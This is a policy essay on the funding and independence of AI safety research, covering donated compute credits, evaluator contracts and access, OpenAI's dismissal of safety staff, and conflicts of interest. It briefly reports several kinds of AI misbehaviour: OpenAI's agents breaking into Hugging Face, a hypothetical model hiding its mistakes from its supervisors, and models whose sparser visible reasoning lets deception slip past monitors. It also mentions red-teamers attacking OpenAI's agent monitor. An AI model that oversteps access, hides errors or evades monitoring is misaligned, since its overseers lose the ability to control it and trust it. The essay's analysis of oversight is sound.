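According to CNA, Nvidia announced on 14 October that it would give Britain $50m worth of computing a year for five years. Most of it is general computing, so researchers should be able to run many different models on it, provided the work concerns the safety or security of AI agents.

Nvidia will pay for researchers to use machines in Britain that belong to its UK "Cloud Partners", companies that rent out computing on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia (2025) said that up to 60,000 of its chips would go into the British data centres of one partner, Nscale. When Nvidia announced the donation, it hadn't chosen the providers, and the technical design and commercial terms were still undecided. Some of the money could return to Nvidia if the providers spend their fees on more of its chips.

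Nvidia's promised $50m of computing is substantial for academic research. Assuming one chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, it would keep about 2,300 chips running for a year, or about 4% of the 60,000 planned for Nscale's British sites. If the rental price fell to $1.50, the number would rise to about 3,800, provided Nvidia's promise stays fixed in dollars and the company charges the market price.

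Nvidia named three recipients: the British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), led by the University of Oxford; the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), led by University College London; and Imperial College London, whose work will include safety engineering and robotics. These three will share an unspecified part of the computing. Most of the computing will go to other British researchers in AI safety and security, but the announcement doesn't specify who will choose them.

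Nvidia should leave that choice to UK AISI, which has already run a large competition for alignment researchers, or to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder. Either could publish its criteria and keep Nvidia's staff off the panel.

The UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* announced two general AI research laboratories, BOLD and SOFAIR, in June 2026, with up to £60m of public money over six years, plus public computing worth tens of millions. BOLD is looking for new ways for AI systems, including robots, to learn. SOFAIR is designing open-source systems that can run on widely available hardware. According to UKRI, both will help researchers start companies. The government first planned a single laboratory with up to £40m. Global Government Forum's *UK government to launch AI research lab to support ‘bold, high-risk’ innovation*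 reported that this laboratory would tackle problems such as invented facts and unreliable reasoning. Progress on these problems would probably make AI safer, but it would also make AI more useful and speed up its adoption, which the government presented as the main purpose.

Nvidia restricts the computing it donates to safety and security work, which should help, but the restriction will be hard to enforce at these two laboratories. According to Nvidia's summary, their share will support work on "fundamental agentic foundation models", the general-purpose models from which developers build agents. Research on those models could easily make agents more capable without making them safer. Even if BOLD used the donated chips only for safety, it could then use its public computing for other work. A strict accounting would compare the safety research the laboratory did after the gift with what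 it had planned before.

The gift could be large compared with the laboratories' other income. Nvidia values the pledge at about £37m a year, nearly four times the average of £10m a year that BOLD and SOFAIR will share if they receive all their public funding. At that valuation, a tenth of the pledge would add more than a third to their resources. But the laboratories can't pay researchers with computing, and some £44m of their cash was still uncertain when they received the promise. UKRI had initially given each laboratory about £8m and made the rest depend on an assessment in autumn 2026.

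Both laboratories also want to reduce reliance on a few large technology companies. Using computing from the dominant supplier of AI chips is a little awkward given that goal, though they may need many chips to demonstrate that their methods work with fewer. Public computing wouldn't free them from Nvidia either. Isambard-AI, which Nvidia's *The AI Makers* calls Britain's most powerful AI supercomputer, is publicly funded but runs on Nvidia's chips.

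A company's stake in research findings depends on what it sells. A bad evaluation of an OpenAI or Anthropic model would probably matter less to Nvidia than to the model's developer, but Nvidia would have much more to lose from research showing that governments should limit the construction of large data centres. Computing donated by a chipmaker is therefore better suited to evaluating models than to studying such limits.

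### What £100m of credits is worth

Suppose one company gives the AI Biosecurity Lab £100m of credits for its own models, valued at list price and valid for five years. The companies haven't published their costs or terms, so the rest of this example rests on four assumptions:

- The Lab uses £60m of the credits, and the other £40m expire.
- Every £1 of use at list price costs the company 40p to supply.
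- With its own cash, the Lab would have bought only £20m of that use, at a 20% discount for large customers.
- It does the other £40m of work only because the credits are free, and that work is worth a quarter of its list price to the Lab.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| List price | All credits offered | £100m |
| Donor's cost of supply | 40% of the £60m used | £24m |
| What the Lab would have paid for the part it uses | £16m for the work it would have bought anyway, plus £10m for the rest | £26m |

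All three figures describe the same gift. The last two are close only by coincidence and would differ more under other assumptions. If the company were so short of computing that every free request displaced a sale at list price, the gift would cost it £60m. If the Lab ran enough useful automated research to spend all the credits, and valued the extra work at half its list price, the gift would be worth £56m to the Lab and cost the company £40m. For a restricted model, the list price may also understate the value of access, or may not exist. A laboratory that urgently needed Mythos for a week might have paid several times the normal rate.

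The press often adds credits to cash. Paul's headline, *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics*, combined the government's £100m with the companies' £200m, and the Cabinet Office also gave a total of "up to £300mn". If both companies gave credits on the assumed terms, the credits would be worth £52m to the Lab, for a total of £152m. Even that is generous, because the two companies' models can do many of the same jobs, which the Lab wouldn't need to do twice.

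That £52m in credits would save the Lab only the £32m it would otherwise have spent on the two companies' models. The Lab could therefore afford the same salaries, buildings and laboratory tests as an organisation with £132m in cash and no credits. The remaining credits could be used only for more computing.

Using the credits might increase the Lab's other costs. If AI agents proposed 5,000 more candidate treatments and each cost £2,000 to test in a laboratory, the Lab would need another £10m in cash. The government has set aside a separate £65m for biological surveillance and countermeasures, which may cover some testing. But a director who treated the credits as ordinary income could easily hire too many people, or produce far more ideas than the Lab could afford to test.

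The choice of measure also changes who appears to pay for most of the Lab. At list price, the companies provide two-thirds of the £300m. At the assumed cost of supply, they provide £48m and the government provides £100m, so the public pays two-thirds. The government could reasonably cite the second calculation if a company wanted influence over the Lab in proportion to its contribution.

A laboratory should therefore report separate figures for its cash, the credits it has been offered and the credits it has used. Outsiders could then tell fairly quickly from the amount used each year whether a headline figure was realistic.

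### The case for accepting

The best reason to accept such gifts is that they can include privileged access to models, which ministers can't get by adding money to a budget. A laboratory preparing for what AI will soon make possible has to work with the newest models, and sometimes with models that the public can't use. A vaccine researcher may also need a version that answers questions about dangerous pathogens that a developer would sensibly block for ordinary customers.

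Free use also lets researchers try things they couldn't justify paying for. A scientist might ask thousands of agents to search for an unlikely cause of an outbreak, knowing they will probably find nothing. With cash, she would have to weigh the search against another colleague's salary. Some of these experiments will be valuable, so the example above gives the extra work some value.

But a government could negotiate access without accepting free credits, and pay for its use as an ordinary customer would. Under the assumptions above, the AI Biosecurity Lab would have spent about £32m over five years on the models it needed. That is almost a third of its public funding, so free credits do help. But it is also much less than £200m, and a government that wanted the Lab to be less beholden to its suppliers could decide it was worth paying.

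### Terms that would make the gifts safer

A company could withdraw a laboratory's access to punish an unwelcome finding, but relying on the company's model can cause problems even if relations stay friendly. Suppose the AI Biosecurity Lab builds an early-warning system on GPT-Rosalind and spends a year measuring how often it raises false alarms. If OpenAI then replaces the model, even for good reasons, the measurements may no longer hold, and hospitals can't rely on the system until the Lab repeats them.

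The contract should give the laboratory at least a year's notice before the company ends the support or retires a model that the laboratory uses, except in a security emergency. It should also let the laboratory keep its instructions, data and results in a form that works with other models. The laboratory needs to test its most important systems on a second company's model from the start, and it should hold enough cash to cover a year of essential use. For the AI Biosecurity Lab, this reserve would be about £6.4m under the assumptions above. Replacing everything it had become used to would cost £24m a year at list price, which is more than its annual cash budget if the £100m lasts five years.

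A new laboratory spends its first year recruiting people and finding a building, and the time limit on its credits may be running during that year. Staff may later run pointless experiments to use up credits before they expire. The credits should become available in yearly instalments from the day the laboratory opens, and the laboratory should be able to carry unused ones forward until the programme ends. The company should charge the lower of its list prices on the day of signing and the day of use, so that it can't reduce the gift's value by raising prices.

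The laboratory could also ask for the right to exchange unused credits for cash at 25% of their face value. In the example, it would receive £10m for the £40m it couldn't use. A company whose costs really were 40% of the list price would spend less on this exchange than on providing the computing. A company that refused probably expected much of the gift to expire, or valued something other than the research, such as future customers.

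Free credits can also steer research towards the donor's products. Suppose the AI Biosecurity Lab could detect outbreaks earlier either by collecting more waste water samples, for £1m in cash, or by having a model analyse the existing samples more thoroughly, for £1m in credits. The Lab would be tempted to choose the analysis even if the sampling worked better. Nvidia's pledge creates a milder version of this temptation. Nvidia says the work it will support includes research using two of its own products, OpenShell and Sentry, but it doesn't require every recipient to use them.

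To keep donated credits from biasing their choice of methods and tools, the laboratory's scientists should choose methods as if the credits cost what the laboratory would have paid for them, and should compare the donor's tools with competitors' before starting a large project. The contract shouldn't require them to use particular software, praise the donor or give it exclusive rights to the results. The laboratory also needs some cash that it can spend only on other suppliers' tools. Otherwise it couldn't act on a comparison that favoured a competitor.

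The same contract should limit what the donor learns. A company needs some information to bill the account and prevent misuse, but its product and sales teams don't need to read a laboratory's unpublished ideas. The companies promised to keep no logs of the British government's early tests. A laboratory working with dangerous biology may have to accept some monitoring, but it can insist that only a small security team sees the records and that the company doesn't train its models on them. The company's support engineers should be under the same restrictions, and should help with projects but not choose them.

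A laboratory can negotiate these terms most easily before the announcement, while the company still wants a minister's public support. It's probably too late to negotiate the AI Biosecurity Lab's headline figures, but the Lab's future director may still be able to settle the expiry date and the terms on data. British researchers have a better chance with Nvidia, which has said that it hasn't yet agreed the commercial terms.

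## Independence in choosing questions, gaining access and publishing

A laboratory can negotiate good terms on money and credits and still have little control over its own research. Independence consists of the powers to set the agenda, choose methods, obtain access to models and records, reach conclusions, publish them, and appoint or dismiss the laboratory's leaders. The amount a company pays does not determine how many of these powers it holds, and even a company that pays nothing may hold some.

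### Two laboratories compared

METR takes no cash from AI companies, and CNBC (2026) reported that OpenAI paid it nothing for investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But METR and its partner, Redwood Research, could study only the records that OpenAI let them see. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they noticed gaps in the data, the investigation grew to six days over three visits, and they received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from their report.

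The non-profit LawZero is in nearly the opposite position. Its award comes from the Alignment Project, whose donors include companies, but LawZero proposed the work itself. It is also building its own system, so it apparently doesn't need access to anyone else's unreleased model. However, donors could score applications, and the award may restrict publication.

| Power | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, without company money | LawZero, with money from a fund that companies support |
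|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Shared, since OpenAI limited the inquiry | LawZero, within UK AISI's priorities |
| Choosing methods | METR and Redwood, using the records OpenAI supplied | LawZero, after advice from UK AISI |
| Obtaining access | OpenAI decided | Apparently unnecessary |
| Reaching conclusions | METR and Redwood | LawZero |
| Publishing | METR and Redwood, after OpenAI's redactions | LawZero, subject to any terms in the award |
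| Appointing leaders | METR and Redwood | LawZero |

The comparison makes company funding look better than it should, because LawZero isn't testing a donor's product. To test whether OpenAI's next model lies, LawZero would need OpenAI's permission, which would put it in much the same position as METR. A government institute can lack even more of these powers. CAISI is publicly funded, yet the White House removed its director after four days.

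A laboratory can also lose control of its research agenda even when no one interferes with its conclusions. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. It shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR was free to reject the argument, but Anthropic had chosen the question. METR had more control over its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which it ran its own exercise on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, though any of them could have declined.

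### Voluntary access since 2024

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. Such memoranda state intentions and usually have no legal force. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to major new models before and after their public release, study their abilities and risks with the companies, and work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. NIST promised the companies feedback but did not mention public reports or a minimum testing period.

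In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements that extended this approach to Google, Microsoft and xAI. Outsiders can't easily compare the terms because the Commerce Department removed the details from its website. The companies still take part voluntarily.

Non-profits had less regular access. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* found no sign of special access between then and May 2024. METR said it had never meant to claim that it was auditing anyone, and that its future role depended partly on whether companies were keen to give it access.

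When companies give outside evaluators access, they often give too little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time. For example, OpenAI agreed to give the non-profit SecureBio five working days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, but NPR reported that SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, suggests that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, so OpenAI's timetable partly determined which questions it could answer. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues complain that it doesn't specify what that means.

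### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised closer access for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems and staff instead of testing one model for a few days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". The White House accord that both companies signed that month didn't specify how to carry out such evaluations.

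The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories ask for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. They also ask companies to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the Forum's own members fit that description.

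In private, the companies apparently asked for more control than their promises implied. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that both were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic said the story did not accurately describe all its discussions, but it confirmed part of it by saying it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to the company.

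Anthropic announced much better terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may publicly question those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the removed material. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with only METR in the highest.

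| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | Without approval, but with redactions that the evaluator can dispute publicly | — |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

In September, Anthropic announced Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Faculty and doesn't pay METR, yet it gives Faculty more limited publication rights. Anthropic says its partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage, but a paid evaluator needs strong publication rights from the start, because the fee already gives the paying company influence.

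OpenAI announced on 22 October that it had run a pilot with METR and Redwood. One employee from each spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to catch its agents misbehaving, and METR reported that the testers found several new weaknesses. METR told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*).

Evaluators who work inside a company can lose some control over their methods. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators and developers each need privacy from the other. A company that sees the tests could train its model to pass them. METR's staff at Anthropic work on Anthropic's computers, so they should either prepare their tests elsewhere or ask for a promise to keep no logs, like the one the British government obtained.

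### What the contract should allow

Larkfield AI, the invented company from the first section, could invite an evaluator to examine its next model. The evaluator might find that the model hides its mistakes from the people supervising it, and send Larkfield a draft report.

The contract should let Larkfield object only to details in a few listed categories, such as customer data, trade secrets, and instructions that would help someone attack a computer system or make a weapon, and should require it to identify the exact words and the category. A contract seen by Reuters can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If such a contract treats everything the evaluator learns on the premises as confidential, the company can stop the whole report without claiming a veto.

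Larkfield should also have a deadline, perhaps ten working days, after which the evaluator may publish. Otherwise Larkfield could delay the report until the model is on sale, which might suit the company nearly as well as suppressing the report. If Larkfield and the evaluator disagree about a redaction, a neutral expert could decide within another five working days, so the longest delay would be three weeks. If the draft describes a security flaw, the evaluator could withhold the technical details until Larkfield fixes it and publish everything else on time.

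Larkfield may point out errors, but the evaluator must have the final say on its own conclusions. For example, Larkfield might remove the number of mistakes the model hid, claiming that the figure would reveal how it trains its models. The evaluator should still be free to report that the model often hides mistakes and that Larkfield removed a supporting figure.

METR already does something similar. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its risk report and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every place where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions, which helps readers see how far those conclusions rely on evidence they can't check.

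A company that can't veto a report can still influence it in milder ways. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Some of those changes may have improved the report, and readers could judge them for themselves if evaluators published the company's comments alongside the final version.

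The contract should also require notice before access ends. Ninety days would usually give the evaluator time to finish its work. A year's notice makes sense for a laboratory that has built its systems on donated credits, but a company is unlikely to promise an outsider a year inside its offices after relations have broken down. Larkfield should have to keep access open while it reviews a draft, except in a security emergency. Otherwise, it could cut off the evaluator if it disliked a draft, before the evaluator could check Larkfield's objections.

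Finally, the evaluator needs to talk to Larkfield's staff. The evaluator may be able to learn what a model did from company records, but can ask an engineer which records are missing. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. The contract should forbid Larkfield from punishing anyone for answering in good faith, and Larkfield should tell its staff in advance which subjects are off limits.

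### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face case.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that three employees it dismissed had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to The Wall Street Journal, it suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal design to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to the researcher. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the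 company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, all three had broken the rules more than once and the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

The employees say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent a proposal to the researcher in question, Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood and was helping METR analyse the agents' logs. Balesni said he had permission to discuss the proposal and had removed the company's secrets from it. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press.

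Wang said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the access itself wasn't the problem.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has described the violations only in general terms and the employees say they never received a written explanation. The disappearing messages also make it harder to establish what Korbak and Balesni told Greenblatt. Korbak calls such messages a basic security practice, but an approved channel that kept a record might have protected him.

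OpenAI's January 2026 policy forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns in good faith, and lets them go to regulators, law enforcement and legislators without telling the company first, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible* (2026). But the policy also lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information as a violation. METR is not a public authority, so an employee who helps it depends on the company's permission, and may discover too late that the permission was narrower than it seemed.

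Korbak said his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. Its engineers know that METR's main contact lost his job and that he says nobody told him exactly why, so they have reason to give short answers to METR's next questions.

Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that the three fired researchers urged OpenAI's leaders not to use the dismissals as a "pretext" for abandoning outside evaluators. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and the pilot it announced on 22 October suggests it hadn't cut METR off.

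Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, apart from a few excluded categories. This helps, but employees also need to know what happens if they misjudge the limits. A company could name approved, recorded channels, respond to honest mistakes with training, and give written reasons for any dismissal that involves contact with an evaluator.

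### Why future access matters to a present report

METR and Redwood did not charge OpenAI for their investigation, but they said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stood by its findings.

This pressure can affect even people who seek no personal gain. An evaluator choosing between "failure" and "weakness" may reason that readers lose little from the milder word, whereas an offended company might deny everyone access after the next incident, and the public would then learn nothing about it. Each such choice is defensible, but twenty of them in one report may leave readers less worried than the evidence warrants, even though no sentence is false.

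An evaluator is under similar pressure whether it depends on a company for fees or for access to records. It can replace a lost fee with a grant, but it can't replace access to that particular company's records.

Anthropic's system of tiers adds to the pressure. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish, and Reuters reported that Anthropic will consider giving it more access and better publication rights after the review. SecureBio must therefore write about Anthropic's weaknesses while Anthropic is deciding whether to promote it. Anthropic says new evaluators need time to learn how its models operate and to build a working relationship, which is a fair reason to widen access gradually. But SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report. Anthropic could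 reduce the pressure by setting criteria for promotion, such as keeping information secure, in advance and letting someone outside the company apply them.

Researchers who use only publicly available models face a weaker form of the same problem. In March 2024 more than 200 researchers asked AI companies to protect outsiders who test their products in good faith. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reported that auditors feared account bans or legal action if they tested models too aggressively. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI* explained that the risk of losing an account can deter researchers who need it for other work.

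Contracts can only partly protect evaluators' independence, because a company can honour every clause and then decline to sign another contract. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the balance of power would change only if the law required outside evaluations and specified how extensive they should be. No such law existed when he spoke in September 2026. Some American legislators want governments to license evaluators, and California has passed a law on this, but a licence alone wouldn't oblige a company to admit an evaluator who had criticised it.

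### Could narrower limits protect companies' secrets?

Companies have good reason to worry about their secrets getting out, because the same few organisations examine competing developers and their staff can't forget what they saw at one company when they visit the next. METR's exercise in early 2026, for example, covered four rivals at once.

Evaluators and companies have discussed a rule barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This is reasonable for individuals but would require a lot of staff. If METR had to assign six different people to each of four companies, it would need 24, almost all of the 25 technical staff it listed in November. Applying the rule to whole organisations would be worse, since there are only a few dozen evaluators in the world and not all of them can do this work.

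The companies have also considered having employees observe the evaluators. This might prevent a leak, but it would reveal the evaluators' methods to the company, and few engineers would admit to a serious problem in front of a company observer. A company could instead supervise access to its most sensitive files and keep the interviews private.

Evaluators can be allowed to see more than they may publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that independent auditors in many industries review confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. An AI evaluator could report that a model exposed customers' data without naming the customers, or that it helped with a difficult step in making a pathogen without describing the step. Such findings could still embarrass the company, which may matter a great deal if it is trying to sell shares, but that doesn't make them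 trade secrets.

A model's architecture, or internal design, is a harder case. Anthropic withholds it from METR because it considers the risk of a leak high. But architecture can affect how well people can supervise a model. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators read this reasoning to work out what OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. The three dismissed OpenAI employees had warned colleagues about new designs that could make models harder to understand or control. An evaluator that is not allowed to ask about architecture could miss the most important change in a new model.

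A narrower rule would let the evaluator publish the effect of a design without explaining how the design works. For example, it could report that a new model writes down far less of its reasoning than the last one, and that monitors therefore catch fewer attempts at deception. The evaluator could often establish this through tests, without seeing design documents. If tests weren't enough, two named people could read the documents in a secure room without taking copies, and agree not to work for a competitor for a year.

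The company would still reveal to competitors that such a design exists, but they may find that out anyway. On 1 September, before OpenAI released Astra, the technology news site The Information reported that the model used a new technique that made it more powerful and revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". An evaluator with access to the design, and the right to publish its effects, could have told the public whether the report was true.

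## Conflicts of interest among donors, directors and staff

An evaluator with a good contract can still go easy on a company if the evaluator's staff own shares in the company or hope to work there. A conflict of interest is a stake of this kind, which could bias someone's judgement or make other people suspect bias. Financial conflicts involve money, such as shares, fees or donations. Employment conflicts come from a past, present or possible future job. Personal conflicts come from relationships, such as a marriage to someone on the company's safety team. A person with a conflict may still be fair, but outsiders usually can't check whether they are.

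### A researcher who owns shares

Suppose a researcher worked for four years at Larkfield AI, a hypothetical company, and then joined an evaluator on a salary of $230,000. She still owns $600,000 of Larkfield shares, and her new employer has agreed to test Larkfield's next model. If her report delayed the release and the shares fell by 10%, she would lose $60,000, about a quarter of her annual salary.

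The evaluator could disclose her holding in the report. This is easy to do, and readers would know to treat her findings with caution, but not how much. She would still have $60,000 at risk, and nobody could see whether it affected how she judged a borderline result.

She could also stand aside from particular decisions, which is called recusal. For example, she might run the tests but leave her colleagues to decide how serious a fault is. This keeps her conflict of interest from affecting the decisions she leaves to others, but if she also chose which tests to run, she has already influenced the result.

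Selling the shares would remove her financial stake, but she would still have friends at Larkfield. Shareholders in a private company often need its permission to sell, so she might have to ask Larkfield for a favour in the middle of the evaluation. If Larkfield had just listed on a stock exchange, she would probably have to wait some months before selling.

Finally, the evaluator could bar her from all work on Larkfield. This is the most reliable response, but it excludes the person who best knows Larkfield's weaknesses. It may also be too narrow, because her shares could rise if a rival's model did badly.

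The evaluator should bar her until she has sold a holding this large, and disclose that it barred her. Disclosure alone is enough for someone who owns a little of Larkfield through a pension fund.

### What AEF-1 requires

Evaluators themselves wrote AEF-1, a standard for deciding whether third-party evaluators are independent. The AI Evaluator Forum, which published the September letter on embedded evaluators, had already issued the standard in December 2025 as *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It includes a checklist that evaluators complete themselves. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), eight organisations founded the Forum, and the European AI Office endorsed the standard's key provisions. The founders include METR, SecureBio and Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems. According to its *Governance* page,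 Transluce founded and chairs the Forum.

| Subject | Requirement in AEF-1 |
|---|---|
| Payment | The company under test has no financial control over the evaluator |
| Ownership | The company under test has no organisational control over the evaluator, and the evaluator discloses any shares in it that a competitor owns |
| Employment | The evaluator states whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor |
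| Disclosure | The evaluator publishes and follows a conflict-of-interest policy, and discloses potential conflicts relevant to each evaluation |
| Access | The evaluator can at least put open-ended questions to the model, has enough computing and time, and controls the scope, methods and presentation of results |

The row on access follows the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). The paper points out that AEF-1 is used to judge a particular evaluation and assumes the evaluator already has sufficient access. An evaluator could meet every condition this year and still have no access to the next model.

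The AEF-1 standard doesn't appear to forbid companies from paying for evaluations. Transluce wrote its conflict policy to be consistent with the standard, and the policy allows paid work. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter, goes further and says that an embedded evaluator should accept no payment that depends on its findings and should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. For example, an evaluator may charge a fixed fee for a test, but it shouldn't also sell software to the company.

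Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, may not meet that condition. Its owner, Accenture, announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models. Whether Faculty meets the condition depends on whether "evaluation organization" includes its parent company. The letter should cover parent companies, since Accenture can set Faculty's budget and replace its managers.

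The most detailed criticism of AEF-1 is Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He objects that the standard runs to about 19 pages and 39 references without engaging with the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields. By comparison, the conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors takes about a page. More seriously, he finds several gaps in AEF-1 that the medical rules cover.

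The ban on controlling an evaluator applies only to the company being tested, so it wouldn't stop OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that tests Anthropic, although the evaluator would have to disclose OpenAI's shareholding. American heart specialists use a stricter rule when they write treatment guidelines. They count a tie to a company as a conflict of interest if that company makes a competing product.

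Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a small investor usually has little. But a critical report on OpenAI from a company that Anthropic partly owns would give OpenAI an easy excuse to dismiss it. The Forum's September letter says that no frontier company should own or govern embedded evaluators, whether or not it is the one under test. The Forum could put that sentence into AEF-1 and add a limit on minority stakes, which the letter doesn't mention.

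He also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about families and friends. It covers shares that belong to a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant, but no specific question on its checklist would catch any of the conflicts in his invented example. In that example, the founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluator with money from his father's charity. The father is an investor in the AI company. During the evaluation, the sister offers the founder a job there at four times his salary.

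The general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts would surely cover the founder's sister's shares, since he could hardly claim they were irrelevant. Bak-Coleman's criticism is therefore stronger against the checklist than against the standard as a whole. But a checklist is meant to catch what people forget or would rather not mention. Adding a question about whether anyone close to the staff would gain or lose from the result would fix most of the problem.

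### Limits on company money at three evaluators

METR is the strictest of the evaluators about cash. It takes no payment for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, and it refuses gifts that employees of frontier companies make or direct. Wealthy Americans often give through a charitable account that somebody else legally controls. If METR refused only gifts that employees made themselves, an Anthropic engineer could pay into such an account and have its manager send METR the money.

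METR would refuse a $50 donation from an Anthropic engineer, but it accepts free tokens worth far more from Anthropic itself. It uses free tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It makes sense for a company to supply the tokens needed to test its own model, but tokens for METR's other work are closer to a subsidy, and possibly a large one. If each of the 27 technical staff listed on METR's website needed the $100,000 of computing assumed for the hypothetical laboratory in Berkeley, the total would be $2.7m a year.

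When Adan and colleagues assess who controls an evaluation's resources, they count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the donor can't withdraw it during the funded period, but company credits as only partly so. METR would be easier to judge if it published the list-price value of the tokens it uses each year, broken down by company and by whether they were used to test that company's own models.

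Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows money from AI developers and their employees, including fees for evaluations, but rules out any funding that would give the funder editorial control or put a subject off limits. In 2025, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic donated from their own holdings, providing 6% and 32% of Transluce's revenue respectively. These donations were all unrestricted, and Transluce received nothing directly from the companies. By November 2026 it had not carried out any paid evaluations.

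The two groups of employees together provided 38% of Transluce's revenue. If Transluce had followed METR's rule, its other funders would have had to give 61% more to make up the difference.

Unrestricted donations give donors no formal say over the research, and some AI company employees presumably donate because they want someone to scrutinise their employers. But Transluce's managers know that almost a third of their revenue came from people at Anthropic, many of whom probably own shares in the company. The managers might hesitate to publish something those people would consider unfair. The donations could also make Transluce slightly too willing to think badly of Anthropic's competitors.

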